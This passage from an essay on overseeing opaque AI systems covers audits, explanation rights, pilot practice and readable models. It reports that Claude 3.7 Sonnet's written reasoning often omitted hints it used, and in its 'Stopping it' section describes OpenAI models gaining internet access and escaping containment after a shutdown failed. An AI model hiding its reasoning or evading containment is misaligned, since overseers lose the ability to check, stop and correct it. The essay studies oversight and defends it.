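Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help, but that reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. In another Anthropic experiment that year, researchers added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

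Tracing the network itself gives better evidence, because researchers can test what they find. After finding the route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they replaced the activity that stood for Texas with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento, as expected if it was using that route. But the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take them hours. They could explain parts of some short answers, but were far from explaining how Claude found a proof of 17 million lines.

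Cynthia Rudin, the advocate of readable models, gave a more general reason for caution in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. If a simple explanation always agreed with the network, people could use the explanation instead. If it agrees nine times in ten, it is wrong the other time, and the user doesn't know when that is. She also reproduced a photograph of a husky with highlighting on the areas that had counted most towards the network's answer, and the highlighting looked almost the same for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

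Even a partial explanation can reveal a class of errors in advance. For example, doctors who knew what the Covid model relied on could test it on X-rays with the shoulders cropped out.

### A legal right to ask why

Someone who has been refused a bank loan needs an explanation of the decision, but doesn't need to understand the inner workings of the AI system involved. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies to most systems that the Act lists as high-risk because of their use, in fields such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The decision must also have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

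The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the deadline for most of these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, as Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main requirements for such systems, so lawyers could dispute whether the delay covers it. December 2027 is the safer date to plan around, because until then a bank may not be able to get the documentation it needs from the system's seller. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the amendments only postponed those demands.

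An older right, under EU data protection law, shows what an adequate explanation might look like. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that sending the customer a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the customer's personal data had been different. Such an explanation resembles the table that would have helped Nora with GOV-1, and a firm can produce it by testing the system from outside.

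Such a right gives people some foresight and a basis for contesting a decision. But a firm could send a clear explanation that misrepresents how its system works, and the customer can't rerun the system to check. The right also does little to help the firm's own staff determine whether the system is accurate.

### Checking a sample without the system

Election officials can check a vote-counting machine without understanding it. In 2017 Colorado became the first American state to audit its machine counts statewide by having people examine a random sample of paper ballots. In the simplest kind of audit, officials keep drawing ballots until the sample leaves little doubt about who won. If the winner beat one opponent by 55 per cent to 45, officials need about 600 ballots on average to keep the risk of confirming a wrong result below 5 per cent. The number is about the same whether 50,000 people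 voted or 5 million. If the sample doesn't support the machine's result, officials count every ballot by hand.

This works because voters marked the paper before the machine read it, so the ballots record the votes independently of the machine. A hospital can do something similar by having doctors judge randomly chosen scans before they see the AI system's answer. The order matters because a wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced radiologists, as the mammogram experiment showed. No patient has to go without the system, since the doctor can look at its answer after writing down her own.

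The samples may have to be large to reveal a rise in errors. For example, the best officials at the council whose program decides 10,000 housing benefit applications a year might decide 500 of them without seeing the program's answers. If the program's error rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent, they would expect to find 15 errors instead of 10. But even if the rate stayed at 2 per cent, they would find 15 or more about one year in twelve by chance. With 1,500 applications, they would expect 45 errors instead of 30, and chance would produce that many less than one year in a hundred. But officials would then be deciding 15 per cent of all applications themselves, which is work the council bought the program to avoid.

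Even then, it would be assuming that the officials are right whenever they disagree with the program. If the program is better than any official, the disagreements mostly reveal the officials' mistakes, and only a separate measurement can show who was right. A laboratory can provide one for a protein, but in other cases measuring carries its own risks. A bank that turns people down never learns whether they would have repaid unless it lends to a few of them at random and accepts the losses. A parole board could hardly release prisoners at random to check its decisions.

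### Practising without the tool

People can judge cases without a system only if some of them still know how. Airlines face the same problem with pilots, who rely on automation for most of a modern flight. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, and all 228 people on board died.

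American rules now require airline pilots to practise flying by hand in a simulator, including at very low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and on departures and arrivals by instruments. Since 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable, but does not require it. In 2016 a government inspector found that the agency was poorly placed to know how often pilots did so.

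The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* points out that pilots still know how to fly, and suggests that they have less autonomy while flying but regain it in design and oversight. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested some of this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had kept most of their skill at the controls, even if they seldom used it. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. Oversight depends on those abilities, and Casner and colleagues thought that pilots might keep them better if they actively followed the flight while the automation was on.

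This remedy suits aviation unusually well. A simulator can reproduce a dangerous failure repeatedly, everyone agrees on what counts as a safe landing, and a regulator can ground pilots who don't practise. In other fields, people might have to practise on real cases. If a clinic worked without AI one day a month, about 5 per cent of its patients would be treated without AI's help, and the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may be less careful on such days. Practising on old cases with known outcomes would be safer.

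Someone also has to insist on practice. Some programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study used AI even after a firm warning not to, so a hospital can't rely on doctors to practise in their spare time. Practice also doesn't help where nobody ever had the skill.

### Learning to handle the system

People can also practise with the system until they have a feel for when it will fail. A dog handler can't explain what goes on in the dog's brain, but often knows when the dog is about to misbehave. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) proposes that professionals such as soldiers and doctors treat opaque AI systems as handlers would, instead of as users.

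Future handlers would be present while developers trained the system. They would see what data it learned from and what mistakes it made, and they would try to trick or break it. Once it was in use, they would decide when it was safe to "take off the leash", help technicians find faults and have a say in retraining. They would also answer for what the system did.

Wood argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency, since owners may trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why animals behave as they do. But trusting a dog is different from predicting what it will do, and Wood grants in a footnote that prediction takes at least some technical knowledge. He also acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because a fault in a networked AI system can spread to many machines at once, while a panicking dog is only one animal. Soldiers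 may also grow too fond of equipment that is meant to be expendable. One reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) consider when to use an opaque system at all, and think the default should be not to. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload deplete and rest restores. In their main example, a commander can cope with the present threat but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens a second front. She may then hand some tasks to an opaque system, such as shooting down incoming missiles, if no colleague or more predictable system can take them on. They think she has delegated too much if she still has plenty of judgement left at the end of the day.

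This is a useful check on people who delegate out of convenience. But the commander can't know in the morning how hard the afternoon will be, and if she plans to finish with almost nothing left, she has no reserve for a surprise. A tired person is also a poor judge of how tired she is. Wood and Rebera admit there is no sure way to stop people losing a skill they always delegate first.

Neither paper tests its proposal, and Wood calls his a sketch. Older research on intuition suggests where the proposals might work. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts' hunches, concluded together in 2009 that a hunch can be trusted only if the surroundings are regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. A dog handler meets both conditions. A doctor whose program changes with every update has less regularity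 to learn from, and if the program predicts cancers ten years ahead, she gets hardly any feedback. A dog also shows when it is nervous, whereas a network's wrong answers may look just like its right ones.

Handling therefore seems most promising for a system that does one job, seldom changes and shows its mistakes quickly. The many users of a general-purpose chatbot can't all attend its training, but a hospital could give its doctors a week to try to fool a new program before they rely on it. This would be cheap and would probably teach them a lot.

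### Stopping it

However well people prepare, they will miss some mistakes, but they can still stop the system without knowing what went wrong. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job. The output also stops if the central system goes down, much as a train's air brakes come on when a hose breaks.

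EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI did not have to explain the model's behaviour before ordering the pause.

Someone has to decide whether an alarm is serious enough to act on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes a rule from August 2026 under which OpenAI pauses an activity if staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue is sensible for opaque systems, since staff who had to prove that an alert was genuine might need an explanation they couldn't get.

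Stopping a system can also help people correct it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that failed during internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and monitoring, then restored limited access.

But the mechanism has to work. In September, an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Even a shutdown that works comes after the mistake, and a trading program can place thousands of orders in 35 seconds. So companies also need reasons to think a system is safe before they run it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes structured, evidence-based arguments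 about risk as a goal. Making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, according to the paper, because new abilities bring new complexity.

OpenAI could pause its research for eleven days partly because no hospital or airline was waiting for the results. A system that other systems depend on is much harder to stop. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to order medicines. Stopping it for an hour costs £10,000 and, if an alarm is genuine, prevents a fault that would do £1 million of damage. The hospital should therefore stop it whenever an alarm has more than a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. Ten years later, the operating theatres, ambulances and local pharmacies all take their schedules from the system, and stopping it for an hour costs £400,000. If a fault would still do £1 million of damage, the hospital should now stop the system only when that chance exceeds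 40 per cent.

To be that confident, staff would have to find out a good deal about what had gone wrong. So once people depend on a system, they again need the understanding that the power to stop it was supposed to make unnecessary. A fault might also do more damage by then, which would justify stopping sooner, but stopping and continuing would both do more harm than they would have at the start.

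In July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. Anyone who deliberately switched off an equally widespread AI system would have to expect similar disruption, and some of the programs that relied on it might keep running on out-of-date information.

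Organisations can make it easier to stop using a system by rehearsing. Many hospitals already practise with paper forms in case their electronic records fail, rather like Winner's week without a device but for a whole organisation. A second supplier also helps, unless both suppliers' systems share the same weaknesses. But only the people who run a system can stop it. Nora can't switch off GOV-1, and a patient who distrusts her hospital's program can only look for another hospital.

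### Choosing simpler tools

The social critic Ivan Illich wanted societies to limit their tools before they became too dependent on them. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), he called a tool convivial if anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. The telephone was one of his examples, because callers decide whom to ring and what to say. Few callers could have explained how a telephone exchange worked, so Illich's test depends more on users choosing the purpose than on their understanding the machine.

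He worried most about what he called radical monopoly, in which one kind of product becomes the only way to meet a need. Cars do this when a city spreads out so far that even people who never bought a car can no longer walk to work. This explains how Premise 4 comes to be true. A chatbot is convivial for someone who asks it for a recipe, but it could become part of a radical monopoly if banks, schools and employers assumed that everyone had one.

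Illich thought people should set limits through politics, but it is hard to know where to set them. He believed that medicine had begun to create new kinds of harm by the mid-1950s. Nearly every child with acute leukaemia died then, but about nine in ten now survive in rich countries. A society that had stopped medicine's growth in the mid-1950s would have given up that improvement.

Rudin makes the narrower proposal that people use models they can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards. Her short list of rules predicts another arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts that may draw on more than 130 pieces of information.

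The maker of COMPAS keeps its formula secret. After a New York parole board turned down a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez, he found a mistake in one of the answers used to calculate his COMPAS score, but he couldn't show how much it had changed the score. With Rudin's rules, he could have worked that out in a minute. The rules may still be unjust, since they count being a young man against someone, but everybody can see this and argue about it.

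People can also catch dangerous mistakes in a readable model before anyone acts on them. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, but only because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed some of these patients. The researchers noticed the mistake because they could read the model's rules, and they feared that a neural network had learned the same thing without anyone being able to see it.

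A 2015 paper compared several newer models on pneumonia data. It measured how often each model, given one patient who had died and one who had survived, assigned the higher risk to the one who died.

| Model | Can people read it? | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simple weighted sum (logistic regression) | Yes | 84.3% |
| Sum of curves, one for each factor or pair of factors | Yes | 85.8% |
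| Random forest | No | 84.6% |
| Boosted trees | No | 84.9% |

Sven Kruschel and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025. They compared seven readable kinds of model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But all 20 datasets were tables, in which each column already means something to people, such as age or blood pressure.

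People give up much more by using readable models where the data has no such columns. Rudin's group has built an image recogniser that identifies a bird by matching parts of it to similar parts of birds in its training photographs. It is nearly as accurate as ordinary networks, but a network still determines what counts as similar. For language, people would give up nearly everything, because no fully readable model can explain a vaccine to a lawyer, let alone prove the Riemann hypothesis.

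An opaque model can still help people make a readable one. The council could ask a language model to write its housing benefit program as ordinary code, have officials read and test the code, and then run it without the language model. The program would lose any accuracy that depends on patterns nobody can write down. For housing benefit that may be very little, since the law already spells out who is entitled to it.
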